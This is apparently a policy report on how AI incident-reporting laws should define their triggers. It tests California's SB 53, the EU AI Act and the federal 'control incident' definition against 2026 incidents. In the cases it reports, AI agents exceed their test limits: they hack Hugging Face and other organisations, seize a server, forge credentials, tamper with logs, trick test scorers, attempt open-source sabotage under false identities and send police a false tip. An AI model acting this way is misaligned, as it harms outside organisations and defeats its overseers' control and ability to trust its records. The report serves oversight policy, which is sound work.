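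The bill had not become law by December. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees some signs that large majorities in both houses might support compulsory incident reporting to Congress. The majorities would need to be large because President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

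Theft of model weights is about as clear as a trigger can be. "Loss of control" is much less clear, because it might cover any agent that leaves its test environment or only one that its developer can no longer stop. These readings would produce very different numbers of reports, so a drafter who lists loss of control as a trigger should define it by events an engineer could observe, such as an agent continuing to run after a shutdown command, copying itself to a computer outside the developer's network, or entering a system that the agent's operator had no permission to use.

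A list should also define what counts as one event. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, with 19 related actions. These could be reported as 19 events, 10 events or one. Gomez and colleagues point to European financial rules that require banks to combine related computer incidents with the same root cause. An AI law could do the same, which would keep the number of reports manageable and show officials which events were related.

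### The control incident

The most detailed federal attempt to describe AI failures without reference to harm is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The three agencies, which cover technical standards, national security and cybersecurity, published it on 16 October as voluntary guidance. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would say AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order told federal agencies to adopt the term, so the definition isn't limited to machines that outperform all humans.

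The guidance filled a gap that companies had pointed out. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments to NIST, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft said existing federal incident definitions do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas cybersecurity incidents target a computer system or its information. The agencies may also have moved away from focusing on harm during the year. In May, NIST's *AI incident response sketching problem space*, a workshop slide deck, described planned work on AI misuse and malfunction as covering "incidents focused on harm".

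Under the October definition, an SI control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or to keep humans in charge. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and spending money without authorization.

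At the water plant, the agent's use of the dosing password would be a control incident as soon as the agent raised the chlorine setting, because its job was to manage maintenance orders. Under this definition, the company would have to determine whether the agent had permission to change the setting, not what might have happened if the engineer had been asleep. A company can usually determine permission from its instructions to the agent and its records of what the agent did.

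"Significant" is one of three words in the definition that still require judgment. It has no threshold, and the agencies leave standard severity scores to future work. In the meantime, they advise each company to set its own indicators and scoring before an incident occurs. That would make each company's decisions more consistent over time, but two companies could still set different thresholds.

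The word "implicit" extends the definition to limits that nobody wrote down. An operator cannot list everything an agent must not do, and without the word, a company could avoid reporting by giving its agents vague instructions that leave few explicit limits to break. But people can disagree about an unwritten limit, and a court might hesitate to penalize a company for failing to report a breach of one.

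The most difficult term is "uninstructed," which means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the agent was obeying a command that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection), or if someone deliberately planted a hidden behavior in the model. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls "uninstructed" the critical qualifier and says the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

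Investigators often can't tell at first what an AI agent intended. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarizes an article, sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, which argues that this is usually the case when an incident occurs. Investigators do have the agent's identity, its permissions and a log of its actions. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but a break-in does look the same to its victim whatever the agent intended.

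The exclusion makes sense in guidance on how to respond, since attacks and unprompted failures require different fixes, but it makes less sense in a reporting trigger. If the duty depends on the cause, a company has a reason to keep looking for a hidden instruction and can postpone its report while it does. A legislature that copies the definition should drop "uninstructed" and require a report whenever an agent exceeds what its *operator* authorized. The company can state in the report whether anyone manipulated the agent, if it knows. The White House's reporting process may be broader in this way, since Hoefer describes its task force as looking at hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) as well as agents that exceed their limits unprompted.

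The agencies also define a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. This definition again requires speculation, but less of it, because the company has to imagine only a breach of its own controls, not a disaster.

### One attempted sabotage under each wording

One of the British test runs shows how much a trigger's wording matters. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project while working on a cybersecurity challenge. It used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards.

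Assume that the law puts the duty on the model's developer and that the institute has told the developer everything.

Under a risk test, the developer has to decide whether the attempt shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. One engineer could reasonably say that it does, since malicious code in popular software can reach thousands of organizations. Another could just as reasonably reply that the agent failed, that customers never get the model without its safeguards, and that everyone already knew it was good at hacking. California's deception provision would not apply either way, because the agent deceived a stranger, not its developer.

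The near-miss test gives a better answer, but a developer could spend most of 72 hours reaching it. The maintainer's refusal was clearly the barrier that prevented harm. The developer would still have to find out whether that harm could have been *serious*, which depends on what the code would have done, how many people use the software, and whether anyone else would have noticed the change.

A short list of reportable events may not cover this case. Nobody stole any model weights, and the agent may not have accessed a system without authorization, because open-source projects invite strangers to propose changes. The remaining event is loss of control, but if the testers could have stopped the agent at any moment, the developer could argue that nobody lost control of it.

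The control incident definition covers the attempt most easily. Nobody told the agent to sabotage a real project, and the action was clearly significant. A ban on attacking outsiders is about as clear as an implicit limit can be, which weakens what would be the developer's best argument, that the testers never expressly prohibited the sabotage. The maintainer's refusal prevented harm, so the attempt would be only a near miss under a harm-based definition, but it is a complete control incident because the agent had already exceeded its task.

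| Wording | Clarity | Breadth | Easiest way to avoid a report | Reportable here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk test | Low | Any sufficiently dangerous event | Deny that the risk rose materially | Disputed |
| Near-miss test | Medium, or high if tied to a named safeguard | Almost any malfunction, unless the law limits it | Claim that another safeguard would have worked | Probably, after research |
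| Short event list | High, except for "loss of control" | Only the listed events | Describe the event as something unlisted | Perhaps not |
| Control incident | Fairly high | Any significant breach of an agent's limits | Call it minor, or blame a hidden instruction | Yes |

A trigger limited to control incidents would not cover the theft of a model's weights or a user getting a model's help with a weapon, because in neither case has an agent exceeded its operator's limits. A law aimed at catastrophic risk would need to list those events separately.

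### Failures that nobody listed

A list of reportable events still requires a judgment about which events are likely steps toward catastrophe, for example that the theft of model weights is one and a chatbot's rudeness is not. With a list, a legislature can make that judgment in advance, over months, in public and with expert advice, rather than leaving it to an engineer deciding alone during an incident. Every company then works from the same list.

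A mistake in the list, however, affects everyone. Some data-breach laws, for example, exempted encrypted data without providing for a thief who also took the key. AI changes faster than data storage. A list from a few years ago might well have included stolen weights but omitted an agent that invents identities to pressure a volunteer programmer.

A list therefore needs regular revision, and SB 53 only partly provides for this. According to the committee's September analysis, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", which determine who must report. The analysis mentions no such review for the definition of "critical safety incident", which covers the events they must report.

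Governments could also test incident categories before writing them into law. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a small international pilot in October 2026, starting with an agreed set of incident categories. He noted that serious failures and near misses may not trigger existing reporting requirements. A pilot would show which categories companies interpret differently, before any penalties apply.

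Ortega's proposal would require a company to report any event that weakens a claim in its national security case. By writing those claims, the company would decide most of what it must report before anything happens, much as the nuclear and aviation rules list reportable events beforehand. When something happens, staff would compare it with the written claims and wouldn't need to imagine a disaster.

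He acknowledges that a company would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, since each one creates more events to report. He tentatively suggests that a government body review the claims and insist on some general ones, for example that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He also acknowledges that his proposal leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, and that some events would remain difficult to classify.

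General claims cover unexpected dangers that specific claims miss, but they make the procedure less clear, because a company then has to decide what makes a risk unacceptable, which is close to the risk test again. One of Ortega's suggestions avoids this problem better than the others. If a company must claim that its list of dangers is *comprehensive*, any dangerous behavior outside the list weakens that claim and becomes reportable. The company then has to decide only whether the behavior was dangerous and whether it was on the list. Ortega also limits his proposal to systems that the public can already use. It would have to cover testing and internal use, as GovAI recommends, to apply to an event like the attempted sabotage.

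Gomez and colleagues propose a flowchart that handles surprises with a separate check for near misses. After checking whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope, an official looks for three things that justify immediate escalation even without confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. The precedent is the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that such treatment is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organization can see both the danger and the damage.

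Incidents that don't meet those conditions go through further checks on patterns, severity and spread across borders. At the last gate, for near misses, the official asks whether a "closely averted incident" has revealed a type of failure that affects other systems or countries. If it has, the result is an alert, which leads to information sharing rather than a full international response.

Of the ten incidents, the framework escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The near-miss gate caught a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed. The actual harm was low, at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. But the framework discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Gomez and colleagues themselves label a near miss. They were testing their own framework, and ten selected cases can't establish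 how often it would fail. The ricin case does show that a framework with a near-miss gate can still discard a near miss.

The gate's wording is still better than asking how bad an event could have been, because someone can check whether the same flaw exists elsewhere. A company often can't do this alone because it doesn't know what its competitors run, but an authority that receives reports from all of them is better placed to check. This suggests that companies should report listed events and control incidents without judging how close they came to disaster, and that the authority should then look for the same failure in other systems. When the valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, nobody had the job of looking for the same failure elsewhere.

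## How different triggers would have handled the incidents of 2026

Six incidents that came to light in 2026 show how these wordings would work in practice. In each, AI agents acted on outside systems in ways nobody had asked for. Nobody has reported a death or injury from these incidents, so a law that applies only after a casualty would not have required a report on any of them.

### What the agents did

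The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents that were stuck on their tasks reached the internet without permission and looked for solutions on other companies' systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board, according to Greenblatt (2026).

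Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack to OpenAI's models until 20 July, after an alert on their own systems.

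About three weeks before that attack, another OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI eventually told the government by writing to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to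 April and that one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers a later, much larger search that raised the count to four, and attributes the incidents to poorly controlled testing rather than models escaping. But Anthropic also faulted the models, finding that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

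Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests produced 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Besides the attempted sabotage of an open-source project, an agent sent real people messages and files intended to make them run malicious code. The institute's security team noticed unusual outgoing data and stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases only a person's alertness had kept the agent from succeeding.

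In the mildest of the six incidents, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real visa application on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete applications in all.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | Who learned of it, and when | Known harm |
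|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Loss of private code and limited internal data |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 18 June | About a month before 10 September | Australian government on 10 September | Access to non-public files |
| Anthropic's models at three organizations | From April | July | The public on 30 July | Unauthorized access, malicious package on 15 systems |
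| Gemini at three companies | Up to two months before disclosure | Unclear | The public, after a reporter's inquiry | Unauthorized access |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub first, then the public on 4 August | None found |
| Anthropic's visa applications | May and August | Late September | State Department on 8 October | None, as the department processed no application |

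### Delay since the event and delay since discovery

Published accounts of the same incident often give very different delays because the delays are measured from different starting points. For the Medicare portal, the figure of 84 days runs from the agent's access on 18 June to OpenAI's email on 10 September. Fischer and Presta's figure of a month starts when OpenAI discovered the access. Both can be right, because OpenAI was unaware of the access for roughly 54 days and then took roughly 30 more to tell the government.

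In another Anthropic incident, on 18 July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and notified the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). Hoefer reports that the police criticized a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, most of which passed before Anthropic discovered it.

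The delay for the visa applications is harder to establish. PJ Media dates the 19 August applications to 2025 and the May one to 2026, while TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* gives only the months. The August applications went unnoticed for between a few weeks and more than a year, depending on the year they were submitted. The State Department heard about them within about two weeks of their discovery.

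Reporting deadlines usually start at discovery, so they can shorten only the time between discovery and reporting. If the Medicare access and the Philadelphia false tip had both been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have brought the Medicare report forward by about 15 days and left the Philadelphia report unchanged. New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought the Medicare report forward by about 27 days and the Philadelphia report by six. Even under New York's deadline, the Australian government would not have been told about the Medicare access until about 57 days after it happened.

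### California's finding on the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). California officials still concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report, according to both GovAI and Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The statute's wording clearly supports the officials on three of the threshold's four parts, but the fourth is arguable.

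The provision on model weights applies only when unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights results in death or injury. The agents spent days inside OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, but nobody was hurt, so the provision would not have applied even if they had reached any weights.

The agents' conduct fits the catastrophe limb better than the result does. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 names. The stricter reading requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, and the loss of four code repositories falls far short of that. On the looser reading, a smaller harm from a risk of that size would be enough. A prosecutor could argue that an intruder with administrator access to a platform hosting other people's software might have done enormous damage. But Hardwareluxx's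 *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the attack left other customers' models and datasets untouched.

The loss-of-control limb doesn't apply because it requires a death or bodily injury, even though OpenAI could hardly have claimed to control agents whose attack it didn't learn of until a week later.

The law's deception provision requires no casualty, and a lawyer could argue that it required a report here. The agents forged administrator credentials on one of OpenAI's servers. Greenblatt adds that they worked for days on tricking the software that scored their tests and tried to tamper with logs. Those are plausibly deceptive techniques against the developer's controls. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this evaluation was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that forging a credential is ordinary hacking, which the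 test was meant to measure.

The last condition is that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and said that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. After saying this, the company would find it awkward to claim that the incident showed no material increase in risk. It could still argue that the model had posed the same danger since its training and that the attack had only revealed it. The officials' conclusion is therefore defensible, but another official could reasonably have read the condition differently and reached the opposite one.

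The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have required a report. It covered loss of control that caused financial or property damage, and Hugging Face presumably spent money on its investigation and repairs. The draft also covered deception regardless of risk. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto the earlier and broader SB 1047. But SB 1047 might not have clearly required a report, because OpenAI could have disputed whether the bill's risk test was met.

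### The EU's handling of the same breach

OpenAI reported the breach to the European Commission's AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required it to, partly because of the definition of "serious incident" and partly because the models were in testing.

The breach caused no death and disrupted no critical infrastructure. It would probably count as a serious incident only if it caused serious harm to property, and it is debatable whether stolen code and compromised servers qualify as such harm. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the breach, but the Commission's non-binding guidance would include it as a cybersecurity breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

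The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that legal experts consider the Act inapplicable to these incidents because of this exemption. A Commission official disagreed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

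The exemption looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because OpenAI was already selling it. An internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI had removed some safeguards for the test, so one could argue over whether this was the same product, but it would be hard to say the model was still in development.

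Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the office judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked both companies for more information. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The office had held enforcement powers only since August, and Euronews called these cases the first test of the limits of the EU's rules.

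After the companies answered, the office sent further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the questions were sent because the Commission still lacked an overall view, even though both companies had filed incident reports. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

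Both Punto Informatico and Fischer and Presta call this process an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious, saying that requests for information always come first and that an investigation could follow. As of mid-October, the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

The two authorities' experiences differ more than their definitions do. Both laws mainly tie reporting to harm, and a company could have argued under either that it owed no report. OpenAI reported to Brussels anyway, perhaps because the Commission's guidance and its power to ask questions made it risky not to report. A regulator can get some reports of harmless failures without a clear pre-harm trigger, but it then relies on companies to read an ambiguous law broadly, and a company with more to hide could read it narrowly.

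### The six incidents under four wordings

The table below compares SB 53 and the EU definition with two alternatives. The first, the increased-risk wording, is the risk test from SB 53's deception limb without that limb's other conditions. The second, a list of observable events, covers stolen model weights and any agent that ignores a shutdown command, copies itself to an outside computer or enters a system its operator has no permission to use. California's conclusion on Hugging Face is the only official finding in the table. The other entries come from applying each trigger's wording to the known facts, and a developer could contest them.

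| Incident | SB 53 | EU "serious incident" | Increased-risk wording | Observable events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No (official finding) | Disputed, though OpenAI reported it | Probably | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No | Probably not | Disputed | Yes |
| Anthropic at three organizations | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Gemini at three companies | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| UK tests | No | Probably not | Disputed | Perhaps not |
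| Visa applications | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |

The list works best on the four intrusions, because a company only has to establish whether its agent entered a system and whether it had permission. Under the increased-risk wording, the company would have to judge the risk of mass casualties from a break-in at a statistics portal, so most of that column is disputed.

The list is weaker on the last two incidents. Anyone may open a public visa form or propose a change to an open-source project, so neither agent clearly entered a forbidden system. A drafter could add an item for agents that, without authorization from their operator, deceive an outside person or organization or submit false information to one. That would cover both incidents and the false tip in Philadelphia.

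It would also cover many trivial events, such as an agent signing up for a newsletter under an invented name. Anthropic regards the real-world impact of the cases it disclosed in October as minimal, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. A legislature could reasonably decide that the visa applications don't need a report within 72 hours. Hoefer thinks they look a lot like a control incident under the federal definition, but they would also have to be "significant" to qualify.

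Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the state to require companies to monitor models in training or testing for behavior that could break through another organization's security and expose its confidential data. This wording closely fits the Hugging Face attack and would probably fit the other intrusions if they put confidential information at risk. It would not cover the visa applications, and whether it covered the attempted sabotage would depend on what the malicious code could have done. The proposal describes a duty to monitor, so the legislature would still have to specify when a company must report what it finds.

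Who the duty binds matters as well as what triggers it. In three of the six incidents, someone other than the model's developer ran or hosted the test: Anthropic's testing partner, the laboratory that tested Gemini, and the UK institute. The institute found the problem and told others. A less open tester might not have told the developer, and a duty that binds only developers would then have produced no report, even with a perfect list of reportable events.

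### The signs OpenAI saw before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's report dates three of them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unapproved message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were communicating through an internal server, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that server.

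These dates let us work out when a report would have been due if each sign had been a reporting trigger. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| What OpenAI noticed | Date | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Agents using an internal server to communicate | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
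| Agents in control of that server | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

Any of the first three signs would have led to a report before the attack under a 72-hour deadline, but only the May sign would have under California's 15-day deadline. A long deadline can therefore waste much of the benefit of an early trigger.

The list of observable events would have missed all three early signs. It covers an agent that enters a system its *operator* has no permission to use, but the server belonged to OpenAI, the operator. The list would have applied only when the agents reached other companies' systems in July. To cover the earlier signs, it would have to refer to systems and networks that the *agent* has no permission to use. This item on the list should probably also require that the agent gained access. OpenAI found that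 agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environments during one training run, and without that requirement a company might have to report thousands of failed attempts.

It is much less clear that an earlier report would have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had the information the report would have contained. After 5 July it took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later. A report filed on 8 July would probably have described a problem the company believed it had fixed. An official would have had three days to discover that the problem remained, with fewer staff and less knowledge of the systems than OpenAI.

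A reporting duty might have done more good inside the company. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. If the law had required a report in May, someone senior would probably have had to approve it, and so would have known about the May event when the server failed. A report form could also include a question about whether the company has seen similar behavior before. We can only guess how OpenAI would have behaved, and the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June might equally have decided there was nothing to report.

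An authority could also have connected what the two companies knew. From 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI knew that its agents had recently broken into a server. An official with both reports might have called OpenAI that day. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so the call would have saved four days at most. The attack had already ended, but four days could matter a great deal in a longer one.

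### How much the incidents prove

None of the agent breakouts so far has clearly met the American state laws' definition, according to Fischer and Presta, even though one was an attack that its own developer considered a warning to the world. A legislator who wants officials to hear when an AI system breaks into another company can conclude, without relying on any forecast about catastrophe, that the present wording doesn't guarantee it.

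The evidence that earlier reports would avert a disaster is much weaker. None of these incidents led to a disaster, so they can't show that a report would have prevented one. In the Hugging Face case, which is the best documented, the company had several warnings and still failed to stop its agents. A skeptic could fairly point out that OpenAI's problem in June was failing to act on information, and that giving the same information to a state office doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

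A skeptic could also argue that these events became public without a legal duty, but disclosure was uneven, and nobody can count the incidents that stayed hidden. Hugging Face announced the attack on itself, Anthropic published the results of its own searches, and the UK institute disclosed its failure within a week. Google disclosed only after a reporter called, and the Commission learned of some cases from the news even though it had incident reports from both companies.

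The clearest benefit on record came from one company learning of another's disclosure. OpenAI went public on 21 July. Anthropic then searched its own tests, apparently in response, and announced three intrusions nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. It extended the search and found the visa applications and the false tip. If OpenAI had instead reported confidentially to an authority that told nobody else, Anthropic would have had no new reason to look. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require developers to routinely share such lessons with the rest of the industry.

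## Enforcing a duty to report when nobody has been harmed

Nobody knows how many AI incidents companies kept to themselves in 2026, and a new reporting duty would not necessarily reveal them. Harm usually leaves evidence outside the company responsible. An injured person sees a doctor, a family may sue, and an insurer asks what happened. A near miss may leave only a few lines in the company's own records. If the company stays silent, an authority sees nothing unusual and has no reason to investigate. A critic could conclude that the only companies to comply with a pre-harm duty would be those that would have reported anyway.

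Even an honest company can't report what it doesn't notice, and OpenAI took roughly 54 days to notice that its agent had accessed Australia's Medicare portal. Reporting deadlines also usually start at discovery, so a company can avoid the duty by not looking. Suppose two developers each have 20 reportable breaches in their records. One searches, finds 15 and reports them, while the other never searches and so owes no reports. The second would look safer to anyone comparing their reports, which might discourage the first from searching again.

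A legislature could start the reporting period when a company *should* have discovered the event. An official would then have to show what a reasonable search would have found, which is difficult unless the law also requires companies to search.

### Requiring companies to look

Constantin reports that the amendment to SB 53 OpenAI proposed in August 2026 would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and confidential data.

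A duty to monitor gives companies much less reason to avoid looking for problems, because not looking becomes a violation. It is also easier to enforce than a reporting duty alone, because an inspector can check whether a company's monitoring works without waiting for an incident or proving that the company hid one. An auditor could have a test agent commit 20 harmless breaches without warning the monitoring team. If the team caught 15, the auditor would have a rough detection rate of 75 percent. A model trying to hide would probably be harder to catch than the test agent, so the detection rate for the most worrying failures could be much lower.

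OpenAI's wording has gaps. It refers to other organizations' security, so it might not cover an agent that took over its developer's own server. OpenAI's agents did this six days before they attacked Hugging Face. Engadget reports that OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity during development, to keep models from circumventing internal controls. This measure could prevent some takeovers but wouldn't require anyone to look for them. The proposal also doesn't mention agents that a company uses for its own work.

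Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept a broader duty to look for incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared AI companies' safety practices in November 2025, signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. They then have 2 to 15 days to tell the authorities, depending on severity. Monitoring outside sources helps when outsiders notice a failure before the developer does, but it won't reveal a near miss that never left the company.

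### Preserving logs and identifying agents

Monitors and investigators both need records. GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve. Without such a rule, a company can delete its logs routinely, and nobody can later tell whether it was hiding something. The rule would make missing logs a violation in themselves, so a company that wants to conceal an incident may have to break the preservation rule as well as the duty to report.

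The rule would need a long retention period. The median delay between an agent's first action and disclosure in Manifold's ledger was 70 days, so if logs had been kept for only 30 days, the record of that first action would have been deleted before disclosure in at least half of the cases. Signatories to the EU code must keep documentation about serious incidents for at least five years, but a breach that nobody has noticed is recorded only in ordinary logs. Agents can also interfere with records, as OpenAI's tried to do in July. The October federal guidance asks developers for tamper-resistant logs, according to Hoefer, but companies are free to ignore it.

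GovAI also recommends more reliable "agent attribution", the ability to establish whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which company was responsible. If developers had to send their agents' internet traffic through registered addresses, a victim could look up the owner and ask questions, and a developer that failed to report would be easier to expose. This would work best for agents that stay on approved routes, because the traffic of an agent that has found its own way onto the internet, as OpenAI's did, may not come from a registered address.

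### Independent investigation

A company can meet its reporting duty with a short, truthful account that leaves out the most important facts, perhaps because it doesn't know them. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It describes the investigations that followed some of the 2026 incidents as limited and voluntary. Those investigations produced concrete lessons, but their narrow scope left important questions open.

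Outside investigators can test a company's explanation and may find incidents in its logs that it didn't report. GovAI also wants developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and someone to check that they do. OpenAI's failed repair in July, days before the Hugging Face attack, is a good argument for this.

An investigation can begin only once someone outside the company knows there is something to investigate. If every report leads to outsiders spending weeks reading internal messages, the company also has a new reason not to file a first report.

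### Protection for candid reports

The more a report reveals, the greater the legal risk to the company that files it. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. These details can help someone trying to prevent the next incident, but they can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, so a careful lawyer would advise the company to write as little as the law allows.

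GovAI suggests piloting safe harbors, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. A law might, for example, prevent plaintiffs and prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but still let them prove the same facts in other ways.

Safe harbors, which protect companies that report, are particularly well suited to reporting duties that apply before harm. If a company gains protection by reporting a death, the family may find it harder to win compensation. After a near miss, there may be no injured person whose claim the protection would weaken. Safe harbors could still reward a company that reported only after a journalist called, so the protection should end if a report is late or omits facts the company knew. They also do little to persuade a company that is confident nobody will find out.

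Trump's AI task force moved in this direction in November, but accounts differ on who would benefit. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk's *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes advice to federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies will report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that *suffer* attacks because AI has overwhelmed their defenses. On Geller's account, a company in Hugging Face's position might benefit, but one in OpenAI's would not.

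### Whistleblowers

When a company conceals an incident, several of its employees usually know. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, explains that California protects any employee who tells the authorities about a violation of the law if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. Failing to report a critical safety incident is a violation, so employees who report the concealment have the same protection.

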